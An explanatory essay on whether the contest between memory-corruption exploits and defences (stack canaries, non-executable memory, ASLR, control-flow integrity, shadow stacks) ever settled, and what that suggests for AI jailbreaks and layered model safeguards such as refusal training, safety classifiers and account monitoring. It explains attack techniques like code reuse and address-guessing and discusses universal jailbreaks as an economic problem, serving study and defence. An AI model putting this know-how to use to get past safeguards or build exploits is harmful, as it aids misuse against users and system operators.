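# Did the contest between software exploits and defences ever settle, and what does that predict for AI jailbreaks?

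## What would it mean for the contest to settle?

Memory corruption is a class of programming error that lets a program's input read or change memory it should not reach. Attackers take over browsers, phones and servers with exploits, which are inputs or pieces of code that use these errors to make a program do what the attacker wants. The contest between attackers and defenders has run for at least three decades. In that time defenders have changed compilers, operating systems, processors and, more recently, programming languages.

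Jailbreaks are much newer than software exploits. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against misuse, so that the model gives help its maker meant it to withhold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of breaking models for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) described a familiar back-and-forth in which attackers came up with something more sophisticated each time defenders made progress.

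So the older contest seems a natural basis for a forecast. But people can easily mean different things when they discuss whether it ever settled, because a defence can eliminate one method of attack and leave attackers in general hardly worse off.

### How a memory error becomes an exploit

A running program keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory, which is in effect one long row of numbered bytes. The number of a byte is its address. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a page for a security course, divides the row into regions. One holds the code, and another holds the global variables, which last as long as the program runs. The heap holds objects that the program asks for as it goes along, such as the parts of a web page. The stack holds the local variables of whichever functions are running at the moment. (A function is a piece of a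 program that does one job and then hands back to whatever called it.)

Some of the data in memory consists of addresses. A pointer is a value that gives the location of other data or code, and C and C++ programs use pointers constantly. A return address is the address of the instruction to go back to after a function finishes. When one function calls another, the processor writes the return address on the stack, very close to the called function's local variables.

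Suppose a function sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in the input without checking its length. A 200-byte name will overwrite the memory next to that space, which is called a buffer overflow. On the stack, the overwritten bytes may include the return address, which is where the processor goes when the function finishes. That address then comes from the input, so whoever wrote the input can choose what the program does next.

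A use-after-free is less obvious. The program frees an object on the heap but keeps a pointer to it. The memory manager then reuses the space for a new object. If the attacker controls what goes into the new object, the program will treat the attacker's bytes as the old object the next time it uses the stale pointer. If the old object held the address of a function to call, the attacker again chooses what the program does next.

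Either error gives an attacker a starting point rather than full control. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013; short for "systematization of knowledge") explains how attackers build on it. Once a pointer is corrupted, the next read or write that relies on it goes to a memory location the attacker chooses. A bad read can leak secrets, while a bad write can change an ordinary variable, such as the one that records whether a user is an administrator, without touching any return address. Even full control of one program may not be enough, since the operating system limits what that program may do. Attackers then need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence.

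### Fixing an error, mitigating it, excluding its class

A software maker that learns of an overflow can fix it by adding the missing length check and sending out an update. This closes one hole on the machines that install the update but leaves any others open, and Szekeres and colleagues judged that finding and fixing all of them was infeasible. Microsoft's experience supports this. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports a talk in which Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented data showing that the company was fixing more bugs every year. Around 70% of the flaws it had patched over 12 years came from memory errors.

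Mitigation leaves the error in place and makes it harder to exploit. For instance, defenders can have the program check for signs of an overwritten return address before using it, or load code at unpredictable locations so that the attacker does not know where to send the processor. Portland State University calls this "damage control". Mitigation is attractive because a single measure, once built into a compiler or a processor, covers thousands of errors that nobody has found yet.

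Exclusion aims to rule out a whole class of mistakes. The rules of a memory-safe language, for example, forbid most memory corruption. Rust enforces them largely when the programmer compiles the code, while Java and Python rely on checks as the program runs. Programmers can still make other kinds of mistakes. But existing code would have to be rewritten, and in 2013 Szekeres and colleagues thought this unrealistic for billions of lines of C and C++, much of it in operating systems and other software that needs low-level control of the machine.

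### How an AI model refuses, and what a jailbreak does

In a jailbreak, the attacker looks for text that makes the model produce a forbidden response. The model is still working as it normally does, with no memory corrupted, and that makes the defender's job harder to define. A defender can check whether a program reads past the end of a buffer, but whether a model should answer a question about a software flaw may depend on whether a security engineer or a thief is asking.

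Companies have responded with layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists training the model to refuse certain requests, placing safety classifiers around it, and detecting abuse offline. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen the traffic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a request that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model, and the user was told of the switch.

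Using a large model to screen every exchange would take a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this. A first check, which takes very little compute, screens all traffic using the main model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that takes more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it only escalates and never refuses. The finished system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

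The outermost layer monitors accounts over time. OpenAI has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Some customers face fewer restrictions instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

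When a system has several layers of defence, "jailbreak" can mean different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and tests them without the classifiers that protect the model in use, so an attack that succeeds in those tests may fail against the product. Getting one bad answer is also very different from having a method that works repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in some domain. A universal jailbreak is the closest thing to a working exploit because the attacker can reuse it, and Davies stresses that it makes possible harmful projects that take many exchanges with the model.

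The software terms apply reasonably well to jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse one known jailbreak resembles a fix, and a classifier resembles a mitigation because the model behind it can still produce the dangerous answer. The equivalent of a memory-safe language is much less clear.

### Three things "settled" could mean

The most modest claim is that a technique is blocked, meaning that it no longer works where the defence is present. Early exploits often put instructions into memory as data and then made the processor run them. On a machine that does not run data as code, that attempt crashes the program. But attackers then turned to instructions that the program already contained, according to Portland State University. The defence stopped the original technique and left attackers with more work. The original technique can still work on old devices and in incompatible programs, which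 lack the defence.

A stronger claim is that the attack still works but costs a given kind of attacker more than it is worth to them. Defenders of both software and AI models have aimed for this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft increases hackers' exploit development costs* reports a plan to make usable flaws harder to find, make reliable exploits more expensive to write, and shorten the period in which an attacker can profit from them. "We want working exploits to be expensive and scarce", a Microsoft representative told the magazine. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

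The strongest claim is exclusion for every attacker, however rich or patient. No budget buys an exploit for an error that is not there.

An uneconomic attack and an excluded one can look identical from outside, because nobody attempts either. But if costs fall, for example because skilled labour becomes cheap, only the uneconomic attack could return.

### A cost test

Whether an attack is uneconomic is partly a matter of arithmetic. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the fact that criminals who work for money need their average gain to exceed their cost, with the failures averaged in along with the successes. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use nearly the same sum: profit per victim, times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Splitting the profit per victim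 into its parts gives a version that will serve for jailbreaks too. An attack pays when

N(pV − u) > D

D is the development cost. N is the number of targets the attacker reaches before a fix arrives, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success, and u is the cost of attacking each target.

The part in brackets is the average margin per target. If it is zero or less, no number of targets will make the attack profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If the margin is positive, the attacker breaks even at D/(pV − u) targets. The average cost per target, D/N + u, keeps falling as N grows. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number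 of victims, and notes that such attacks are a minority of attack types, because almost any work on individual victims makes the cost grow too quickly. They are also conspicuous, which alerts defenders.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have tended to leave obscure software alone. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), large fixed costs also lead mass attackers to exploit only one flaw per version of a program, to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and to be slow to take up new ones.

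The attacker need not be the person who bears D. Once someone has published a working exploit or jailbreak, the next user avoids almost all of D, and the test becomes whether pV exceeds u. Davies uses the time needed to break a model as a rough measure of difficulty, and reports 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The team already knew about the 10-minute attack from public sources.

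V is a bigger problem. It is easy to estimate for a gang that sells stolen card numbers, hard for a government that wants to read a rival's messages, and harder still for someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake. *Measuring Return on Attack*, a University of Innsbruck research project on exploit prices, suggests that defenders invest until attacks are no longer profitable, but adds in brackets that non-rational attackers complicate this. Profit is the wrong measure for such attackers, though an attack may still be "uneconomic" for them because they can run out of money or time.

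The number of targets an attacker needs to recover the cost of an exploit depends heavily on who the attacker is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million to develop. A criminal gang makes $500 from each success, succeeds half the time and spends $50 per target. Its margin per target is 0.5 × $500 − $50, or $200, so it needs more than 10,000 targets before the fix arrives to make a profit. A state buyer pays the same $2 million but values access to each target's phone at $1 million. It succeeds 80% of the time and spends $50,000 per target, so its margin is $750,000 and it needs only three targets. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues more generally that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, and so must pick victims of above-average value.

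Here is what two defences would do to these attackers:

| | Criminal gang needs | State buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | more than 10,000 victims | 3 targets |
| Development cost triples to $6 million | more than 30,000 victims | 9 targets |
| Chance of success falls to a fifth of its former value | no number is enough | 19 targets |

Microsoft's stated goal was to triple attackers' costs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In this example, that would stop a gang that could reach only 20,000 people, but not a state with a dozen targets. Faster updates also hurt the gang more than the state. If a quick fix limits the gang to 5,000 victims at the original prices, it loses $1 million, but the state may have reached its three phones on the first day. The cut in the chance of success hurts the gang even more. Its margin falls to exactly zero, which settles the contest over this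 exploit for the gang at any scale, while the state only faces a higher price.

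## What did canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation cost attackers?

In the mid-1990s, an attack on a stack overflow took little work to develop because attackers could follow a known method. A single over-long input put the attacker's machine instructions into the program's memory and overwrote the return address to point to them. *Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010) traces the idea from a 1972 US Air Force study through the Morris worm of 1988 to the November 1996 tutorial that made it common knowledge. According to *StackGuard*, by Cowan, Pu and colleagues, by 1998 would-be attackers had to do little more than find a badly protected buffer in a program with high privileges and build the exploit.

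The recipe relied on three properties of ordinary computers: a program did not check whether its return address had changed, the processor would run anything in memory as code, and a given program's code and data were at the same addresses on every machine. Stack canaries, non-executable memory and address space layout randomisation (ASLR) each removed one of these properties.

### The canary

StackGuard, announced in December 1997, was an extension to a C compiler. When a function starts, a program compiled with it places a secret value on the stack between the function's local variables and its return address. Cowan and colleagues called this value a canary, after the birds that Welsh miners took underground. An overflow writes bytes in order, so it can't reach the return address without first overwriting the canary. Just before the function returns, the program checks the canary and halts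 if it has changed. The program picks its canaries at random each time it starts, because an attacker who knew the value could include it in the input.

Cowan and colleagues tested StackGuard, a compiler that adds canaries, on eight programs with working exploits in circulation. Without StackGuard, seven of the exploits gave the attacker full administrator rights, and the eighth gave control of a web server's process. With canaries in place, all eight failed, including two against flaws that became public only after the team had built the compiler. But two of the eight didn't touch the return address and failed more or less by luck, because the canaries had shifted the memory layout they relied on. Those two worked again once the testers adjusted them.

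Canaries added seven instructions to each function call. That more than doubled the time taken by a trivial function, and slowed a small program for indexing source code by 42% to 80%. A full compiler, which does more work per call, took only 6% to 7% longer. Later versions were faster, and by 2013 Szekeres and colleagues put the average slowdown at under 1%. Programmers had to recompile their software but did not have to change its source code.

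Within a day, Newsham (1997) pointed out the main weakness on the Bugtraq mailing list: "You are only protecting the return address". Overflows could still change other variables on the stack, in the heap and in global data. Cowan (1997) agreed, and quoted another security researcher, Steve Bellovin, on an early version of Unix whose login program kept its "logged in" flag right next to an input buffer. Some errors also let attackers choose where to write, so they can bypass the canary without changing it. An error that reveals the contents of memory (an information leak) may disclose the canary itself.

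The canary stopped attackers from exploiting the easiest version of one kind of error. In Meer's timeline, they moved on fairly quickly, with a guide to heap overflows appearing in January 1999 and ways around StackGuard published in May 2000. Defenders improved the canary too. ProPolice, a successor that OpenBSD had adopted by 2004, rearranged the stack so that an overflowing array would hit the canary before other variables. Microsoft's version came about five years after StackGuard but still reached the mainstream several years before canaries did on Linux.

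### Non-executable memory

An operating system manages memory in pages, typically blocks of 4 kilobytes, and gives each page its own permissions. Under non-executable memory, a program may write to a page or run code from it, but never both. An attacker's input must arrive in a writable page, so the processor will not run it.

A Linux developer known as Solar Designer applied the rule to the stack alone, in a patch that predates StackGuard. PaX, a project to harden Linux against memory errors, extended it to the rest of memory from October 2000. The common Intel processors of the time had no execute permission for individual pages, so PaX imitated one in software, which made programs noticeably slower. AMD and Intel then built the permission into their chips, and the slowdown almost disappeared. Microsoft began using it in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, "albeit four years late", as PaX remarks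 on its website.

Non-executable memory leaves a gap in browsers, which compile JavaScript into machine code while a page is open and so need memory they can both write to and run code from.

Attackers responded with code reuse, which builds an attack from the program's own instructions. Solar Designer published the first known example in August 1997, against his own patch. The exploit pointed the return address at a function in the standard C library. Nearly every Unix program loads this library, and it includes functions for running other programs.

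Defenders knew this and deployed non-executable memory anyway. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) gives two reasons why that seemed sensible. An attacker who can only call existing functions one after another can't write a program with loops and branches. And a library's maintainers could remove any function that turned out to be especially useful to attackers.

Shacham showed that neither limit was real. His method uses fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, instead of whole functions. The attacker fills the stack with the fragments' addresses, so each return leads to the next fragment. The fragments are hard to remove because many of them are there by accident. Instructions on Intel chips vary in length and run together without gaps, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one will run different instructions. Shacham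 compares this to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address". The C library he examined had enough fragments to carry out any computation. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later and fuller account, extends the result to SPARC, a very different family of processors.

Non-executable memory made attacks harder to build, but it did not limit what an attacker could do after taking control. An attacker who injects instructions needs to know little about the program around them, while one who chains together fragments of existing code needs to know exactly which instructions sit where. Bittau, Belay and colleagues note in *Hacking Blind* (2014) that attackers had to obtain a copy of every combination of operating system and program version they wanted to attack, and build an exploit for each. This added substantial work, especially for attackers who wanted to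 reach many different machines. By 2013, according to Szekeres and colleagues, tools could do some of that work by generating the chains automatically.

### Address randomisation

To reuse a program's existing code, an attacker needs to know its address in memory, which address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides. Each time a program starts, the operating system shifts the stack, the heap, the libraries and, in the fullest version, the program's own code by random offsets. Correct programs still run normally, but an attacker who uses an address from an earlier run will probably send the processor to something meaningless and crash the program.

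PaX introduced address space layout randomisation (ASLR) in July 2001 "as a stopgap measure", according to *20 Years of PaX*, a 2012 retrospective talk by the PaX Team. OpenBSD began shifting the stack a month later. Its developer wrote that the change didn't "really give any real security" but had very little overhead and would hinder unskilled attackers, in a note preserved by isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that examines OpenBSD's defences. Windows Vista was the first version of Windows to enable ASLR by default, about five years after PaX introduced it. *An analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista* found flaws in Vista's version that made addresses easier to guess than they should have been.

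The protection ASLR gives depends on the number of random bits. A secret of k bits has 2^k possible values. If the secret stays fixed, an attacker who tries each value once needs (2^k + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 2^(k−1). If it changes after every try, a failure rules nothing out, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k and the average is 2^k tries. For 16 bits, the averages are about 32,768 tries for a fixed secret and 65,536 for a changing one. Changing the secret after every try therefore only doubles the work, which is the same as adding one bit.

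In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) calculated how long it would take to guess a randomised address, then tested this with a real attack. On 32-bit machines, PaX could randomise only 16 bits of a library's address, because the low 12 bits give the position within a page and changing the top four would have fragmented memory too much. The team added a known type of overflow to the Apache web server and attacked it over a network with PaX's defences switched on. Apache replaces a crashed worker process with one that has the same memory layout, so the team could keep guessing at the same addresses. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810.

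That works out at about 150 guesses a second. Here is how long a fixed secret would last at that rate:

| Random bits | Where they occur | Average tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | PaX on 32-bit Linux | 32,768 | under 4 minutes |
| 20 | the most that 32-bit systems could easily offer | about 524,000 | about an hour |
| 28 | 64-bit Linux, as Bittau and colleagues describe it | about 134 million | about 10 days |
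| 40 | the least that Shacham and colleagues expected of 64-bit machines | about 550 billion | about 115 years |

Ten days is an optimistic estimate for the attacker, since nearly all of those 134 million tries would crash something. The move to 64-bit processors therefore strengthened address randomisation more than any refinement of it on 32-bit processors did.

Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines ASLR did little more than slow down worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. Brad Spengler, the developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux defences that includes PaX, objected to their test in a message that Eren (2004) reproduced on another mailing list. He said that the test allowed 150 simultaneous connections on what looked like a local network, and that a feature of Apache's stack had spared the attackers from guessing another 24 bits.

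His better point was that wrong guesses cause crashes, which defenders can act on. PaX's designers had always meant ASLR to be used with a monitor that would shut a program down after a few crashes. If the monitor acts on the fifth, the attacker has about one chance in 13,000 of guessing 16 bits in time. Each crash can also leave a record for the administrator to analyse, which may reveal a flaw that the attacker had hoped to keep secret.

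Shacham and colleagues had considered such a monitor but doubted its value, because anyone could then take a service offline by crashing it a few times. They quoted an estimate that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. Spengler asked what 100,000 stolen card numbers would cost. Both sides seem right about the case they had in mind. The experiment shows that a short secret is nearly worthless if attackers have unlimited guesses, but is a decent defence if they get only five and the operator can tolerate the outages. Many operators couldn't, or at least didn't, accept outages, and their servers kept restarting after each crash.

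### When a service restarts with the same secrets

Bittau and colleagues found that restarting could be much more damaging than you would expect from the 2004 arithmetic. They attacked services on 64-bit Linux with canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR enabled. They needed 640 tries to find the layout, whereas guessing it all at once should have taken 2^27 on average. The complete attack took under 4,000 requests and about 20 minutes, and it worked without a copy of the program.

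The attackers could guess the secret one part at a time. The service crashed if a part was wrong and survived if it was right, and each part stayed the same after a restart. The number of tries for each part therefore added up instead of multiplying. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough.

Shacham and colleagues had shown that picking new secrets adds at most one bit of security, which is correct when a guess is simply right or wrong as a whole. It helps more when the attacker can learn the secret piece by piece, because a fresh layout after each crash makes everything learned so far useless. Bittau and colleagues report that their attack can't succeed against a fully randomised service that does this. However, many servers save time by copying a process that is already running, which also copies the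 old layout.

### Reading the secret instead of guessing it

Address randomisation (ASLR) moves a region of memory, such as a library, as one block, so the distances inside it stay the same. If an information leak reveals the current address of one function in a library, the attacker can calculate the address of everything else in that library without guessing.

The PaX design document of 2003 already granted that an attacker who can read the program's memory will succeed with "100% reliability", as will one who can do the damage by changing data without knowing any addresses. It also justified combining several imperfect defences. Critics tended to dismiss non-executable memory because attackers could reuse the program's existing code. They could equally have dismissed a defence against code reuse because attackers could still inject code, but each objection holds only when the other defence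 is missing.

By 2012 attackers routinely used information leaks. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past both non-executable memory and ASLR, and all six combined an information leak with code reuse. Five targeted software that runs scripts supplied by the attacker, such as a browser or Flash. A script can read the leaked address and build the rest of the attack on the victim's machine in a fraction of a second. The sixth targeted a file server, where the attackers had to get the address sent back over the network, which is usually harder.

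### Why these three and not something stronger

Researchers had proposed defences that would have left attackers far less room. Szekeres and colleagues compared a number of them, and the pattern in who adopted what is not subtle:

| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | about 0% | 5% | yes | writing past the canary |
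| Non-executable data | 0% | 0% | yes | code reuse |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% | 0% | yes | information leak |
| ASLR for the whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | no | information leak |
| Original control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | no | loose rules for returns |
| Full memory safety added to C | 116% | 300% | no | none listed |

The slowdown figures are approximate, since most were measured by each tool's own developers on different machines, but the gap between zero and 116% is too wide for that to matter. Szekeres and colleagues estimate that a defence is unlikely to be widely adopted if its overhead exceeds roughly 10%, and mention that some in the industry would say 5%. Linux distributions wouldn't accept even a 10% slowdown to randomise whole programs on 32-bit machines, so they left the main program at a fixed address, where attackers could look for code fragments to reuse.

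Compatibility was an obstacle as well as speed. A research system called WIT, which restricts what each instruction may write to, slowed programs by about 10% on average, but nobody adopted it. Szekeres and colleagues blame its need to analyse a program together with all its libraries, because real programs load libraries that other people compiled separately. Full memory safety has a similar problem. It records the limits of each pointer, and if an unprotected library changes the pointer without updating the record, the next check raises a false alarm and crashes software that had been working for the customer.

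A canary avoids all this because the same function sets and checks it, and no other code needs to account for it. The operating system and the processor can enforce non-executable memory on their own. A maker could switch on both of these, and ASLR for libraries, for nearly everyone without asking programmers to rewrite anything. All three are now so common that students on Portland State University's 2026 course have to turn them off before they can study a plain overflow.

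Defenders therefore chose defences mainly by what users would tolerate, and only secondarily by how much trouble they caused attackers. They also chose defences with known weaknesses. Code reuse had been public for about seven years when Microsoft added non-executable memory to Windows XP, and PaX had described how leaks weaken ASLR well before Vista came out. Responses to all three defences already existed when ordinary users got them, so attackers only had to get good at using them, which was less work than inventing new ones.

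### From one bug to several

In 1996 one stack overflow was often enough to take over a program. Bittau and colleagues write that on a 64-bit system with all three defences, attackers would normally need a second flaw that leaks addresses. The exception these researchers had found was services that restart with the same secrets. Attackers may also need a leak to get past a canary.

Counting the bugs an attacker needs overstates the change somewhat, because one flexible bug could both reveal an address and corrupt memory. Szekeres and colleagues argue that attackers can turn any memory corruption error into a leak, and in all six exploits they list, the attackers used an error that let them write to memory to make the program reveal an address as well. Inflexible bugs lost most of their value, such as an overflow that can only write forward from a fixed point and gives the attacker no way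 to read anything back.

Attacks continued. In 2012, contestants at hacking competitions broke into Google's Chrome browser four times, and *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, noted that memory errors still ranked among the three most dangerous kinds of software error.

Needing several flaws hurts attackers because fixing any one of them breaks the whole exploit. Suppose a software maker has a 10% chance each month of finding and fixing any given flaw. An exploit that relies on one flaw lasts ten months on average. With two flaws it lasts a little over five months, and with four, less than three. Attackers have to find more flaws and then have less time to recoup what they spent, unless they have spare flaws to replace the ones that get fixed.

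## Did control-flow integrity and shadow stacks close the remaining routes?

In 2012, most exploits still depended on changing an address that the program would later jump to. Canaries and ASLR guard against this with secrets, which a leak can reveal. Control-flow integrity (CFI) instead checks the jump itself. In *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), Abadi, Budiu and colleagues aimed for a defence that would hold even if the attacker controlled all of the program's data memory.

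### Checking each jump against a map

Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination written into the code. An attacker can't alter the code while the program runs, so these jumps need no check. Indirect jumps are risky because the program looks up their destination as it runs, and an attacker may have changed it. They include returns and calls to a function whose address is stored in a pointer (indirect calls).

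CFI starts with a map of the program, the control-flow graph, which lists where each jump may go. Abadi and colleagues produced the map by analysing the finished program before it ran. They put a number, or label, at each permitted destination of an indirect jump. Just before the jump, an added check reads the label at the destination and stops the program if the label is wrong.

Their example is a function that sorts a list. Whoever calls it also passes a pointer to a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both comparison functions carry the label 17, and the sorting function checks for that label before it calls one. An attacker who overwrites the pointer can still reverse the sort order. But they can't make the sorting function call something more useful, such as a function that starts other programs, because that function doesn't carry the label.

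The labels don't need to be secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them. The checks rely on three assumptions: the labels appear nowhere else in the code, the program can't modify its own code, and the processor won't run data as code. Without the third, an attacker could inject instructions with the right label in front of them. Under these assumptions, Abadi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of a computer, a program with the checks never leaves its map.

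They also found that CFI would have stopped the exploits used by the Blaster and Slammer worms, and it defeated all 18 attacks in a test suite that other defences had failed. It would not have stopped Nimda, a worm that sent servers web addresses they parsed incorrectly, which made them launch a command shell, because the servers' code followed only paths that the map allows.

### Why returns need a shadow stack

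Suppose a program calls the sorting function from two places. The map has to let the function return to either, because both are legitimate. The correct one depends on which call happened last, and a fixed map can't record that. For a common function, such as one that copies memory, the map may permit returns to hundreds of places.

A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of each return address where the attacker can't change it. When a function returns, the program uses the protected copy, or compares the two copies and stops if they differ. This normally leaves one permitted destination instead of hundreds. Abadi and colleagues also built a shadow stack. Together with labels, it slowed programs by 21% on average, compared with 16% for labels alone.

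Calls have no equivalent solution, and more precise checks on them take more time. Suppose one call may go to function A or B, while another may go only to A. If A and B share a label, the second call can also reach B. To prevent that, the defender has to put several labels on A and check for more of them, or make a second copy of A.

The map is never exact. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016), in a survey also called *Control-Flow Integrity*, explain that the analysis has to work out in advance which functions a pointer could point to, and no known method always gets this right. When the analysis can't rule out a target, it has to permit the jump, because forbidding a legitimate one would crash a working program.

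### The loose versions and how they failed

Few software makers would accept a 16% slowdown. CFI also had to analyse all of a program's code together, which ruled out separately built libraries. *WarGames in memory*, a survey of attacks and defences, attributes CFI's early lack of adoption to this requirement. The analysis often needed source code or debugging information that companies don't ship with commercial software.

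Researchers responded by loosening the rules. bin-CFI used two labels for the whole program, one for the destinations of calls and one for those of returns and indirect jumps. CCFIR used three, with a separate label for returns in security-sensitive functions. Under such rules, a function can return to the instruction after almost any call in the program, even if that call was to a different function. Abadi and colleagues had already suggested a version with one or two labels, reasoning that it would at least stop jumps into the middle of functions, which some exploits need.

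Loose CFI still looked strong by the usual measure, because it blocked an estimated 98% or more of the places an attacker could otherwise jump to. In *Out Of Control* (2014), Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested whether the remaining 2% were enough for an attack. They took the strictest rules then available, those of CCFIR, and adapted a real Internet Explorer 8 exploit so that every jump complied with them. The exploit worked on Windows 7 with non-executable memory and ASLR switched on, and it needed only one bug. They also found many suitable code fragments in Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader and Firefox.

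The attack was harder to build than an ordinary code-reuse attack because the permitted fragments were longer and had more unwanted side effects, so fewer of them could be combined. Göktaş and colleagues accept that even loose CFI makes attackers work harder, and they recommend adding a run-time check that each function returns to its caller.

The 98% was misleading because an attacker needs only a handful of fragments. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program with 10 megabytes of code, where a defence that removes 99% of the possible destinations still leaves 100,000. The average also gives a useless destination the same weight as one that can launch other programs. Burow and colleagues add that practically every CFI design reports a reduction of more than 99%, so the figure can't distinguish good designs from bad ones.

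### The best map anyone could draw

*Control-Flow Bending* tests whether these failures come from loose rules that better analysis could fix. It assumes a perfect map, which permits a jump only if the program makes that same jump in some normal run. Nobody knows how to build such a map, but any stricter one would break the program, so an attack that works against the perfect map works against every fixed map.

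Carlini and colleagues then looked at six real programs with known bugs. They asked whether each bug would still let an attacker write to memory freely, and what an attacker who could do so once would be able to achieve:

| Program | Does the bug still give control of memory? | Arbitrary code execution with a perfect map | The same with a shadow stack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | yes | yes | no |
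| Apache (web server) | no | yes | yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | yes | yes | yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | yes | yes | yes |
| Xpdf (document viewer) | not tested | yes | no |
| MySQL client (database tool) | not tested | yes | no |

The last two columns apply to an attacker who already controls memory. "No" means that the researchers found no way to do it, which doesn't prove that none exists. They didn't test two of the cases in the first column because they couldn't reproduce the public exploits.

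CFI stopped some attacks. It made the Apache bug useless, because the bug only let an attacker redirect a jump. In nginx, only the master process launches other programs, so CFI with a shadow stack left no permitted path from the process under attack to the code that launches them. An attacker could still read that process's memory, though. CFI gave almost no protection to smbclient, which carries out commands on a file server. An attacker who controls its memory can make it carry out other commands using the jumps it always makes.

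The clearest example of the problem is Wireshark, which can save a recording of network traffic to a file. If an attacker changes the file name in memory just before the user saves, Wireshark overwrites a file of the attacker's choosing while running the same instructions in the same order as in an ordinary save. This is a data-only attack, which changes a program's data without diverting its control flow. CFI can't detect it because CFI only checks control flow.

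Data-only attacks existed before 2015, as Bellovin's example of the "logged in" flag shows, but they had been less convenient than taking over the program's jumps.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that CFI isn't secure unless something also protects returns. CFI with a shadow stack forces attackers to tailor their work to each program, which raises the development cost D in the cost test and makes it harder to spread over several programs. The combination does much less to protect a program whose normal functions are already powerful.

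### Hardware takes over the checks

Abadi and colleagues thought in 2005 that it was unrealistic to expect processor makers to support control-flow integrity in the near future. Intel later added support with Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), which includes a shadow stack. According to the slides *Intel CET Linux Summit NA 2026* (2026), each call instruction writes the return address to both the regular stack and the shadow stack, and each return compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ. Ordinary instructions can't write to the shadow stack. AMD's recent processors have a compatible version.

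The other part of CET, indirect branch tracking, requires indirect calls and jumps to land on a special marker instruction. Compilers put this marker at the start of functions that a program may call through a pointer. The scheme amounts to CFI with a single label, so it stops jumps into the middle of functions but doesn't distinguish one marked function from another. FineIBT restores some of that precision by adding software checks for more specific labels.

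Arm's processors can protect return addresses without a second stack, using pointer authentication. The processor uses a secret key to compute a short code from the address, and stores the code in unused bits of the address. Before the function returns, the processor checks that the code still matches. This again relies on a secret, but the key stays inside the processor, so a leak of the program's memory won't reveal it. Newer Arm designs also offer a shadow stack, called the Guarded Control Stack.

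With hardware support, a shadow stack slows programs only slightly. In *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*, Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2024) measured average slowdowns of 0.4% and 1% on two sets of standard benchmarks, far below the roughly 10% at which defences tend to fail to gain adoption.

### Why Linux users mostly don't have it yet

Microsoft adopted these defences fairly early, and began building a coarse form of CFI called Control Flow Guard into Windows in the mid-2010s. Chrome has used the hardware shadow stack on Windows since 2021. Linux has been much slower, even though most of the preparation is done. *Add x86_64 Shadow Stack support for Linux*, a proposal on a Python forum, notes that Fedora has built CET-compatible packages since 2018, and Ubuntu has done so since version 24.04.

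A compatible program doesn't get a shadow stack automatically. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, the program or the software that loads it must request one. A documentation patch from September 2025, archived by Patchew (2025), still lists "disabled" as the default.

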